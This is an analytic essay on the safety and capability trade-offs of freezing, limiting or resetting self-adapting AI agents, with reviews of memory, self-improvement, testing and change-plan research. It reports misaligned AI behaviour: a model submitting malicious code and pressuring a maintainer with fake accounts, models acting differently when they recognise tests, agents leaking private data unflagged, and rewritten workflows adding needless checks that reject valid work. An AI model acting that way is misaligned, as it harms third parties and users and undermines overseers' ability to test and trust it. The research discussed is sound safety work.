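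With the frozen memory, the rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taken by itself, Claude's increase of six tasks could be due to chance. If memory had no effect and the 21 results were independent, the rate would rise in all 21 about once in two million tries. The results are not independent, because the models shared tasks and methods, but the pattern is still hard to explain by chance.

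This result also shows that making an agent's memory read-only does not make its contents safe. But a read-only memory lets the developer test the agent with the exact memory it will use, so a rise from 17% to 23% would show up before release.

When the memory kept growing, the harmful rate rose early and never returned to its starting level. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, it went from about 52% to just over 55%. Retrieving more experiences at a time made agents less safe, even though each experience was harmless.

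A longer input can itself make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the experiences with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's harmful rate on the browser tasks was 38% with the extra instructions, 51% with experiences and 37% with neither. The extra instructions added clarifications and constraints, which may have encouraged caution, so neutral text would have made a cleaner comparison.

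Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the experiences, which record how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Some of the decline, though, came from the agent getting better at carrying out tasks. In 39% of the household tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unsafe, the main cause was that its memory helped it produce output in the right format. Its earlier "safe" results on those tasks were at least partly failures to carry them out.

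Zhao and colleagues also tested storing refusals. They added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's experience and varied whether the memory recorded refusals, completed tasks or both. Recorded refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful actions, but the agent then refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. Records of completed harmful tasks made the agent even less safe. To use stored refusals as a remedy, a deployed agent would also need a reliable way to tell which of its past tasks had been harmful.

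### Newer models

Most of those models date from 2025. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The paper also dealt with a problem that affects any study of agents over time, which is that the agent's inputs can change too. When an email assistant was run on the archive of the energy company Enron, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the messages became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. A simple chart of violations over time would have made this change in the mail look like a change in the agent.

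The researchers therefore saved read-only copies of the memory at different lengths and gave the agent the same test tasks with each copy. For one set of tests, they planted fake passwords in a software developer's files. The agent could read the files, but a password in its replies, logs or new files counted as a violation. Its memory held up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine, harmless work.

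Violations rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and software platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other, so results from one platform may not apply to another. There were only 20 tasks, so those rates represent two and six violations. None of the agents flagged its actions as unsafe.

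In tests of simulated office assistants, violation rates depended heavily on the design of the memory. Systems that searched their whole history reached rates of 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent exchanges usually stayed between 10% and 20%. In a typical failure, an assistant at a medical practice answers one diabetic patient with details from another's records. The researchers chose test tasks that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates are a poor guide to how common such failures are in practice.

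Stored preferences can distort actions in a less visible way. For example, an agent with a note that its user likes to save money might choose the cheapest setting for a backup that has to be reliable. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error in 105 scenarios. Across eight models, irrelevant preferences degraded the settings that agents passed to their tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the error, so this too was a stress test.

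### Whether curated memory restores the tested behaviour

Operators who want to keep a growing memory can try to clean it. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filled agents' memories with both correct and misleading entries and measured how often the misleading ones led to unsafe behaviour. These are the results for Qwen3-235B in the third of three rounds.

| Defence | Unsafe answers to questions | Unsafe multi-step tasks |
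|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| Safety instructions | 45.4% | 84.3% |
| Safety instructions and a tool for correcting memory | 16.7% | 70.0% |

The correction tool worked much better on questions than on multi-step tasks. A false statement about a medicine conflicts with information from the model's training, whereas a stored procedure that skips a security check may have appeared to work every time. The tool's effectiveness also depends on the model that uses it. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, it reduced unsafe answers to questions only from 89.8% to 76.0%.

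Another approach is to test each new memory before accepting it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a method that typically needed 20 to 40 checks per proposed update. It reports that the method kept harmful updates to between 2.5% and 4.5% while improving performance. At those rates, 1,000 updates would include 25 to 45 harmful ones, and one harmful update seems to have been enough to cause the customer-service agent's collapse.

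An operator could also inspect memories as the agent retrieves them, before it acts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught at least 97% of upcoming violations in their office tests. Its overall scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms, so the monitor would suit an agent that can retry the task without its memory.

### When the old version is also wrong

If an agent has changed for the worse, an operator may want to go back to an earlier version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when going back works. They had language models with fixed weights repeatedly rewrite small programs that check whether an agent has permission to act. The original programs were correct, and the rewrites were meant to make them more efficient.

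One improvement stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the permission's version number changed. This passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on approval from elsewhere, which could lapse without changing the version number. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions. The original programs, which checked permission every time, were still correct.

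That result favours the fixed version, but another change in the rules made every stored program wrong. The only safe response was to pause until a person or a model produced a correct one. An operator therefore has to test an old version against current conditions before going back to it. In 22 of 48 longer runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old test scores, although its archive contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores, the system chose correct programs on the original tests, but a few still failed on new combinations of events.

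In a related experiment, systems that retested programs before using them still benefited from change. They finished with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

### What a reset does not cover

A full reset returns the agent's own software to the state that testers examined, but it cannot reverse changes the agent has made elsewhere. An agent that edits a company's shared documents may read its own text again the following week, so the documents act as memory that survives the reset. For robots, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that going back to earlier software cannot undo physical harm.

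A reset between tasks also has no effect during a task, and some tasks are now very long. When the context fills up, the surrounding program usually replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects an operator's rules. For example, an agent might be told early in a session not to email anyone outside the company, do a long series of other jobs, and then be asked to email an outside lawyer.

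None of seven models broke a rule while it was still in the context. After one summary of the context, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Whenever the summary kept the rule, agents obeyed it. Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models learn in training. The summaries in the test were very short, and longer ones preserved more of the rules.

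A simple remedy is to reinsert the rule after each summary, which returned violations to zero when Chen tried it. Rules in the system message, a part of the input that many programs never summarise, were also safe. But the operator has to know in advance which sentences matter, so a rule that a user mentions halfway through a task may not be protected.

Other changes over a long task are harder to repair. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that each doubling of the number of steps that depend on one another cut the odds of success by about a third, or by half if the program also compressed the context. At those rates, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on tasks with two such steps would succeed about 61% of the time with 32, or 36% with compression. Better models would start with higher success rates, but an operator would still need to test the agent on tasks as long as those it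 will face.

Averages also hide occasional breakdowns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context filling up. The test is an early one and current models may break down less often, but a short trial before release could easily miss such a failure.

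Splitting long work into short tasks with a reset after each would avoid some of these problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites web agents that completed 40% to 50% of tasks given separately but under 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. But the agent must then pass its results from one task to the next, and the text that carries them acts as a small memory.

### Why control proofs do not carry over

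Runtime assurance works regardless of what the controller has learned, but it needs an equation for the plant, a measurable safe region and a verified backup. Most agents have none of these, so runtime assurance usually can't replace restrictions on their memory.

An agent's "plant" consists of customers, colleagues, websites and other software. No equation gives the range of replies to an email the way dx/dt = x + u gives the movement of the nose. Without such an equation, engineers cannot calculate how close the agent may get to an unsafe state before a backup must take over.

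The safe region is just as hard to measure. A monitor can read a pitch error many times a second, but no sensor detects whether a customer has been misled, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. In the office tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the judge agreed with people about 91% of the time, making it useful for research but far too unreliable for a verified monitor.

Stopping is the natural backup for an agent, and in this respect many agents are easier to protect than an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. But stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave both copies unusable. A backup also cannot recall an email or a payment once sent, so a monitor has to check such actions in advance instead of waiting until the agent nears a limit.

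Some narrow tasks come closer to meeting the conditions. In Chen's experiment, an ordinary program detected forbidden actions, such as an email to an outside address or a purchase above $100. An operator could run the same program before each action and block the forbidden ones, even if the agent had forgotten the rule. A daily cap on refunds would have limited the losses when the customer-service agent's behaviour collapsed, whatever was in its memory. These checks need no model of how customers behave, but they protect only against the harms they measure.

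A few physical tasks could meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a server room to save electricity. Engineers can measure that the room warms by 0.5°C a minute without cooling, and they know the servers are safe up to 32°C. An ordinary thermostat can take over and restore full cooling within four minutes, during which the room may warm by 2°C. If a verified monitor switches to the thermostat at 30°C, the room should stay within its limit whatever the agent has learned. This guarantee holds only while the measurements remain accurate. If the company adds enough servers to double the rate of warming, the engineers have to lower the switching temperature to 28°C.

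## What capability an AI agent loses without adaptation

An agent can learn useful things in service, and an operator who freezes it gives up those gains. But the loss is often smaller than published results suggest. Researchers usually compare an agent that has notes, tools or code drawn from experience against the same model without them. A developer can often produce the same notes and code before release and test the finished version, so the operator loses only the gains that could not be produced that way.

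An operator can freeze the agent's weights, then its tools and code, then make its memory read-only, and finally reset it after every task. The agent loses a different capability at each step.

### Fixing the weights

Researchers have mostly studied self-training in the laboratory, so there is little evidence on how much an agent would gain by updating its weights while deployed. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on their own correct answers to medical exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. The smaller model's anatomy score fell as it trained on the later subjects.

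Yu and colleagues explain the loss with an approximation. If a weight has the best value for the old tasks, changing it by d raises the error on those tasks by about hd²/2, where h measures how sensitive they are to that weight. Changing a weight with h = 100 therefore raises the error as much as a change ten times larger to a weight with h = 1. To reduce the loss, they estimate how much each weight mattered for earlier subjects and penalise changes to the important ones most heavily. The smaller model's final anatomy score was 30.5% with the penalty and 29.4% without it, and the larger model's was 70.3% with it and 68.9% without it.

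This training took place in stages, so a developer could do the same work offline and test the result before release. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a similar compromise in which agents in use collect experience as text, and periodic training then builds it into the weights.

Agents probably lose little capability at present if only their weights are frozen, because they can still improve a great deal through changes to their code and memory.

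### Fixing the tools and code

The largest measured gains come from agents that rewrite their own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a programming agent that could only run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, diagnosed that agent's failures from its test logs, and had the agent add a feature to its own code. Every version that could still edit code joined the archive, so the search could return to an older version if newer ones stopped improving.

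Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The share solved rose from 20% to 50%, and the final agent was about as good as the best verified open-source agent designed by hand. A single run took about two weeks. The new features were mostly sensible engineering, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. The researchers deliberately started with a basic agent, so a well-engineered product would probably gain less.

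Later systems have reported larger gains. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare their own attempts at different tasks, or their attempt at one task with another agent's, before editing their code. This comparison helps to distinguish a real weakness from an accident on one task. The researchers tested the resulting agents on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works in this field, gives results for SICA, an agent that edited its own code over 15 rounds.

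| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50 SWE-bench tasks | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Up to 200 SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 225 Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 225 Polyglot tasks | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The systems used different models, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The searches also tested their changes on tasks from the benchmarks used for the reported scores, which may inflate those scores. But much of the improvement carries over to other benchmarks. The agent that Zhang and colleagues developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one developed on Polyglot.

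The improved code also works with other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. Liu and colleagues moved their final code from a small Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then scored 96.9% on Polyglot.

A developer can therefore keep nearly all of this gain by running the search before release, freezing the best agent and submitting it for approval. Reviewers would need to check more than the agent's scores, because a change that raises them may also reduce refusals. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a similar step removed most of an agent's refusals.

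An agent that cannot adapt at runtime loses the ability to build a tool for a problem nobody foresaw. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a software fault. An operator could keep much of that benefit by letting an agent write temporary tools and deleting them when the task ends, but the agent would be using tools nobody had checked.

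### Making the memory read-only

Early results made memory look very valuable. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a series of 812 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. When a language model judged that the agent had completed a task, the agent stored the steps as a general routine. For example, it learned to find a place by name on a map, and later used that routine as the first part of finding a postcode.

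The agent completed 35.5% of the tasks. The best published agent without such a memory had completed 23.5%, but it received the web pages in a different format. When Wang and colleagues ran that agent with the same format as their own, it completed 15%, so the gain with the format held constant was about 20 percentage points. Most of the learning happened in the first 40 or so tasks.

Newer models gained much less from the same method. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its own method, which draws lessons from failures as well as successes. These are the success rates on 684 WebArena tasks.

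| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, adding ReasoningBank's memory to the agent raised the share fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent used only about 4% more tokens than it did without memory, because it needed fewer steps.

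An operator could also use the extra computation to let the agent work for longer. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested this in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), using 655 WebArena tasks and three models, with three runs of each. They allowed agents with memory up to 10 steps per task and a plain agent up to 15. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent succeeded on 44.8% of tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task, while an agent with the ReasoningBank memory module succeeded on 39.3% and used about 83,000. The plain agent also had the highest success rate with the other two models, although with GPT-5.4-mini it used more tokens than two of the three agents with memory.

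The comparison was not quite even, because Hajimiri and colleagues also removed duplicated text from the web pages that the plain agent read, and Ouyang and colleagues had allowed up to 30 steps in their own tests. The result shows that more steps can be a better use of a limited budget, but memory may still help an agent that already has enough steps.

### How much a frozen memory keeps

All the memories in those WebArena tests kept growing as the agent worked. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) studied memory that stops growing before the test. Each model practised on one set of tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for email, payments and shopping. It wrote short lessons from its attempts and merged the duplicates. The researchers then froze the lessons and gave the model 168 new tasks.

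| Model | Without lessons | With all its lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% |

Jayaram and colleagues treat a difference of less than about five tasks, or 3 points, as noise, so the gain for GPT-5.5 is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 16 tasks and gpt-oss-120b gained 19. The full set of lessons raised DeepSeek's computation by 78%, because the model rereads them at every step. A smaller set of 47 lessons, each of which had come up at least twice, gave a gain of 5.9 points and raised computation by 27%.

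These agents would have lost no capability under a read-only rule, since their lessons were already frozen. The same is true of *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a newer memory system that learns from one set of tasks and is tested on another. It raised average success across four kinds of task by 8 to 20 points, depending on the agent and model.

Freezing the agent's memory also gives people a chance to correct mistakes in it. One lesson, drawn from many practice runs, was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back less than full. The agent assumed that a full page held 20 items, but the app's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. An IBM researcher reworded the lesson, and the score on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not let a memory update itself unattended without some signal of whether its lessons are correct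 or current.

Memory that keeps changing may not stay useful. *COUNTERMEM* reports that ReasoningBank's score on new tasks rose as it gathered experience, then fell. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of storing experience from a stream of problems. An agent that repeatedly rewrote its lessons scored 43.2%, one that only added new lessons scored 50.0%, and one that kept the raw records of its attempts scored 76.6%. Each rewrite built on earlier ones, so small errors accumulated.

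Memory can also make a capable model perform worse. *REM* (2026) gave five models notes from earlier work on repairing software. The three weaker models gained between 1 and 4 points, but the two strongest lost between 2 and 9. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The notes seem to have helped weaker models find the fault but distracted models that could have found it unaided. *REM* ran each model only once, and its result conflicts with IBM's finding that strong models make good use of a large memory. The kind of lesson stored may explain why the results differ, since even a very capable model cannot work out an app's default page size by reasoning.

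An agent with read-only memory therefore seems to lose little capability when the developer can practise on tasks like those the agent will face, but it loses more when the tasks are new or the lessons go out of date.

### What companies deploy

Some companies already sell agents that learn from their own work. Jayaram and colleagues report that IBM uses their system in its CUGA agent and its watsonx Orchestrate platform. They also describe a feature of Anthropic's managed agents called "dreaming", which reorganises an agent's memory, removes stale entries and keeps the most recent value when entries contradict each other. Keeping the most recent value suits facts that change, such as a delivery address, but it would replace a correct old note with a mistaken new one.

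Both companies' systems change text, not the model's weights. A rule that only froze the weights would not affect them, but a rule that made the text read-only would require changes to products already in use.

### Resetting the agent after every task

A full reset does the most harm to work that continues from one day to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that spends a week debugging a large program. If it remembers nothing, it has to relearn the program's layout on Monday, and it may retry the repair that broke the program on Friday. With read-only memory, the assistant could at least reread Friday's conversation or files it had left behind, but a full reset removes those too.

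*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared agents that carried information over with agents that did not. A memory program called Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's average progress score, from 0.178 to 0.343. But none of the three memory programs in the study reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator who wants to know how much a reset would reduce an agent's performance has to test that agent's model and memory program together.

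### Skills that agents lose by adapting

Yu and colleagues also tested agents whose weights never changed. In one experiment, a language model stored notes on solving maths problems in one subject, then kept updating the same notes while working on another. Its average accuracy on the first subject fell from 83.9% to 81.6% because new notes had displaced useful old ones or competed with them when the agent searched its memory. When notes that had repeatedly proved helpful were protected, accuracy was 83.3%, which recovered about three-quarters of the loss.

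In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They started with a workflow that suited simple requests and had a language model rewrite it after it failed on complex ones. The rewrites kept adding checks. Each check made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together they made the agent reject valid actions and abandon requests it could have completed.

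The remedy was to remind the model, at each rewrite, of what had made the original workflow succeed. These were the average final scores when GPT-5.1 did the rewriting.

| Tasks | Ordinary rewriting | Rewriting with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |

Both columns show results from after the rewriting, so the 11-point gap on simple tasks (about eight of 68) measures how much the remedy helped, not how much skill the agent had lost. The memory experiment is better evidence of loss because it compares the same agent before and after, and the agent lost only 2.3 points there.

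That decline is smaller than many of the gains from memory, so adapting can still be worthwhile overall. But an operator who measures performance only on the newest kind of work would not notice it. The remedy also requires a person or program to record which old skills matter.

### Whether further progress depends on learning in service

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that agents will become superhuman largely by learning from their own interactions. Zhao and colleagues cite this view and add that the supply of human-written training data is levelling off. Human writing also mostly records what people already know, whereas an agent that tries something and observes the result can discover what nobody has written down. Silver and Sutton envisage agents that learn continuously over months or years, instead of in short, separate conversations.

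If they are right, freezing agents will sacrifice more capability as time goes on. A frozen agent might match an adaptive one today and be far less capable than it in a decade, so current benchmarks could understate the capability lost by preventing adaptation.

Programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves are good evidence that learning from experience works. But they played their practice games before anyone relied on them, and their developers could freeze the result. European aviation regulators likewise accept reinforcement learning in a simulator but not in flight. Silver and Sutton's argument supports learning in service only where a developer cannot reproduce the relevant experience beforehand. For example, a developer can simulate chess perfectly but not a particular company's customers.

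Newer fixed models have overtaken older models that adapt. On the four websites common to both WebArena studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory did better than GPT-4 with Agent Workflow Memory. On the shop's administration site, for example, it scored 44.5% and GPT-4 scored 29.1%. In the SWE-bench tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54% of the faults with no memory and only a command line, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 50% after two weeks of rewriting. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and surrounding software differed, but they suggest that switching to a newer model can improve scores as much as extensive adaptation of an older one.

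An operator can sometimes use a newer model and let it adapt too. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained 7 points on WebArena when it was given memory. Better fixed models reduce the capability lost while waiting for an update, but they do not eliminate the loss.

Longer inputs and retrieval can also replace some learning. Retrieval means searching a store of documents and adding the relevant ones to the model's input, so a fixed agent can use a price list or manual that changed this morning. If people maintain those documents, the agent is not adapting itself. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that simply retrieving records of similar past tasks worked better than several more elaborate memory methods when agents had to use tools, though the elaborate methods could do better on websites.

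Giving an agent more text can lower its success rate. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on the shopping site, the agent succeeded on 49.7% of tasks when it retrieved one past experience and 44.4% when it retrieved four. A longer input lets a fixed agent consult more information, but someone still has to choose what is relevant.

### The cost of scheduled updates

If developers improve agents only through approved updates, the agents fall behind between updates. Suppose, for illustration, that performance drops by one percentage point a week after each update and that the next update restores it completely. With T weeks between updates, the loss grows from 0 to T points and averages T/2 points.

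| Time between updates | Updates per year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 4 | 6.5 points |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 2 points |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.07 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra updates. Going from four updates a year to 13 cuts the average loss by 4.5 points, while going from 13 to 365 cuts it by less than 2 more. If testing takes two weeks, every update is already 2 points out of date on release, and the average losses rise to 8.5 points with four updates a year, 4 with 13 and 2.07 with 365. Moving from 13 updates a year to daily updates then only halves the loss, roughly, whereas without the testing delay it would nearly eliminate it.

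The rate of decline matters most, and one point a week is fast. One of the fixed hospital models that Kopanitsa followed lost about 4 points in 18 to 24 months, or roughly 0.05 points a week. At that rate, updating every 13 weeks would mean an average loss of about 0.3 points. An agent that works with fast-changing software might decline more quickly, so its operator would have to measure the rate before choosing how often to update it.

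The calculation also assumes that every loss is gradual and that an update can repair it. If a website changes its login page, an agent can suddenly start failing at every task on that site until someone fixes the problem. An average over the whole interval understates how bad the weeks of failure are for the people who depend on the agent.

Scheduled updates help even less with knowledge about one user or one project. The assistant that broke a program on Friday needs that information on Monday, and an update on a 13-week schedule would arrive long after the project had ended. Even a daily update might not help, because the assistant's developer may have no right to see the customer's code and no reason to put one customer's details into a shared model.

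The customer could keep a file of project notes and approve each addition, which preserves the lesson but takes some staff time. Alternatively, the operator could let the agent write its own notes and delete them when the project ends. A bad note would then last weeks instead of years, but during those weeks the customer would be relying on an agent that nobody had tested with those notes.

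## Whether a restriction on AI agents could be tested and enforced

An operator can retest an AI agent whenever its notes change by running many cheap copies of it at once, which nobody can do with an aircraft. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its agent fails seriously in fewer than one task in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the agent must complete 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. If each task takes two minutes and 1,000 copies work in parallel, the test takes one hour.

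Cheap retesting weakens the certifiers' argument about versions for an agent that does short tasks, provided that the tests resemble its real work.

### How much an hour of testing shows

An accounts-payable agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and schedules the payments. If it handles 500 invoices a day and fails on one in 10,000, it fails on average once every 20 working days, which is too often if a failure means paying a fraudster. To show that it fails less than once in ten years, the company would need 3.75 million tests without a failure, which would take about five days on the same 1,000 copies.

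A good agent can also fail the short test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. A fairer test would use 170,000 tasks and allow up to ten failures. It would take under six hours and give the same assurance about the limit, and this agent would pass it 97% of the time.

Frequent updates require even larger tests. Suppose the company updates the agent's memory every week, and every version is just bad enough to deserve rejection. A test that wrongly passes 5% of such versions would have a 93% chance of passing at least one in a year. If the test used 240,000 tasks a week and still allowed ten failures, that chance would fall to about 5%. The larger test fits into an eight-hour night, but at five cents a task it costs $12,000 a week. Few companies would pay that much to let an agent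 keep notes on invoice layouts.

These figures assume that the test tasks are independent and typical of real work. If testers make 30,000 invoices by varying 300 templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, they have effectively run only 300 tests. A result with no failures then supports a limit of one failure in 100.

Tests on typical tasks can also miss rare dangers. If one real invoice in 100,000 includes a skilfully forged request to change bank details, a random sample of 30,000 will contain no such case about 74% of the time. Testers can add thousands of forgeries, but only the kinds they have thought of.

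The company could instead let the agent process real invoices while staff continue to make the payments, and compare the agent's decisions with the staff's. These tasks are as representative as any test can be, but at 500 invoices a day, collecting 30,000 takes 60 working days. Long tasks cause a similar delay. If each task takes a week, 1,000 copies of the agent need 30 weeks to finish 30,000.

### Models that recognise tests

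A model can also behave differently when its reasoning identifies a task as a test. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. AISI ran the exercise under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

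*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 100 simulated exercises and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement in those rates to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models also recognised far more often that their alignment was being tested. By contrast, the possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. An inspector who saw only the improved rates would conclude that the newer models were much safer.

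Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, which they were. It might behave better or worse if it took the setting to be real.

An agent can get a perfect score because the attack is difficult. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but when it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than the harm or the limits of the task, so it might have attacked if the attack had been easier.

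It is difficult to hide from an agent that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment, and despite the precautions the agent identified the organisation and one of its operators. An accounts-payable test is easier to disguise because the company can reuse old invoices and emails. Still, passing the test is better evidence that a model doesn't make honest mistakes than that it behaves well when unobserved.

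### A change plan for one agent

A company could write a plan for such an agent like the FDA's change plans for medical devices. The limits and intervals in this draft are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Rule for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| What it may remember | How each supplier lays out its invoices, which budget an order belongs to, and which employee answers queries. Every note records its source and expires after a year. |
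| What it may never change | Suppliers' bank details, the $10,000 limit on payments without human approval, its own instructions and tools, the test tasks, and the logs. |
| Tests before new notes take effect | New notes wait until the end of the month. The agent then uses them on 30,000 fresh test invoices. It must make no serious error, and no more small errors than the originally approved version, within a set margin. |
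| Rollback | The company keeps every approved memory for a year and holds each payment for a day, so staff can restore older notes and cancel recent payments. |
| What ends the permission | A payment to an unapproved account, an attempt to alter anything on the "never" list, or a change of the underlying model. Memory then becomes read-only until the company approves a new plan. |

The plan uses the short test, so over a few years a bad set of notes may well pass. The items on the "never" list limit the damage only if ordinary code enforces them. Before each payment, a small program would check whether the account number is on a list that only staff can edit, and block the payment if it isn't.

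A written instruction would not be enough to enforce a restriction. Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 statements to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. In simulation, the model continued the attack in every run, although it usually agreed, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, where it may work better, but a failure rate near 12% would be disastrous for payments.

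The monthly test has to catch mistakes that code cannot. Suppose staff approve three invoices without order numbers from a paper supplier, and the agent notes that this supplier never needs one. The plan permits the note because it is about invoice layout, and the note breaks none of the fixed limits. But someone imitating the supplier, perhaps with help from one of its employees, could then get paid for goods nobody ordered, as long as each invoice stays under $10,000 and the money goes to the approved account. The test will expose the problem only if it includes invoices from familiar suppliers with no matching order.

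The plan ends the permission when the model changes because the tests covered the notes and the model together. A lesson that helped a weaker model may mislead a stronger one, as in the software-repair experiments. Older notes also need a new test before staff restore them.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, to check whether the model is still the approved one. If anyone changes even a single weight, the hash will almost certainly change. In the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that AI developers file the hash of each new model with an auditor a fixed number of days before they use it internally for anything beyond safety tests. Hashing also works for the accounts-payable agent's instructions, tools and stored notes.

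A matching hash shows that an approved file exists, but an inspector would also have to check that the agent is running it. Most companies use a model on its developer's servers and never see the weights, so the inspector would need access to those servers or a statement from an auditor with that access. The inspector could also replay old requests and compare the new answers with the originals, but would have to compare many, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware.

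The company could log every change to the agent's memory, with each entry including the hash of the entry before it. If somebody deleted or altered an entry, the hashes that follow would no longer match. The inspector could rebuild the memory from the log, compare the result with what the agent is using, and check that every change has a dated test result.

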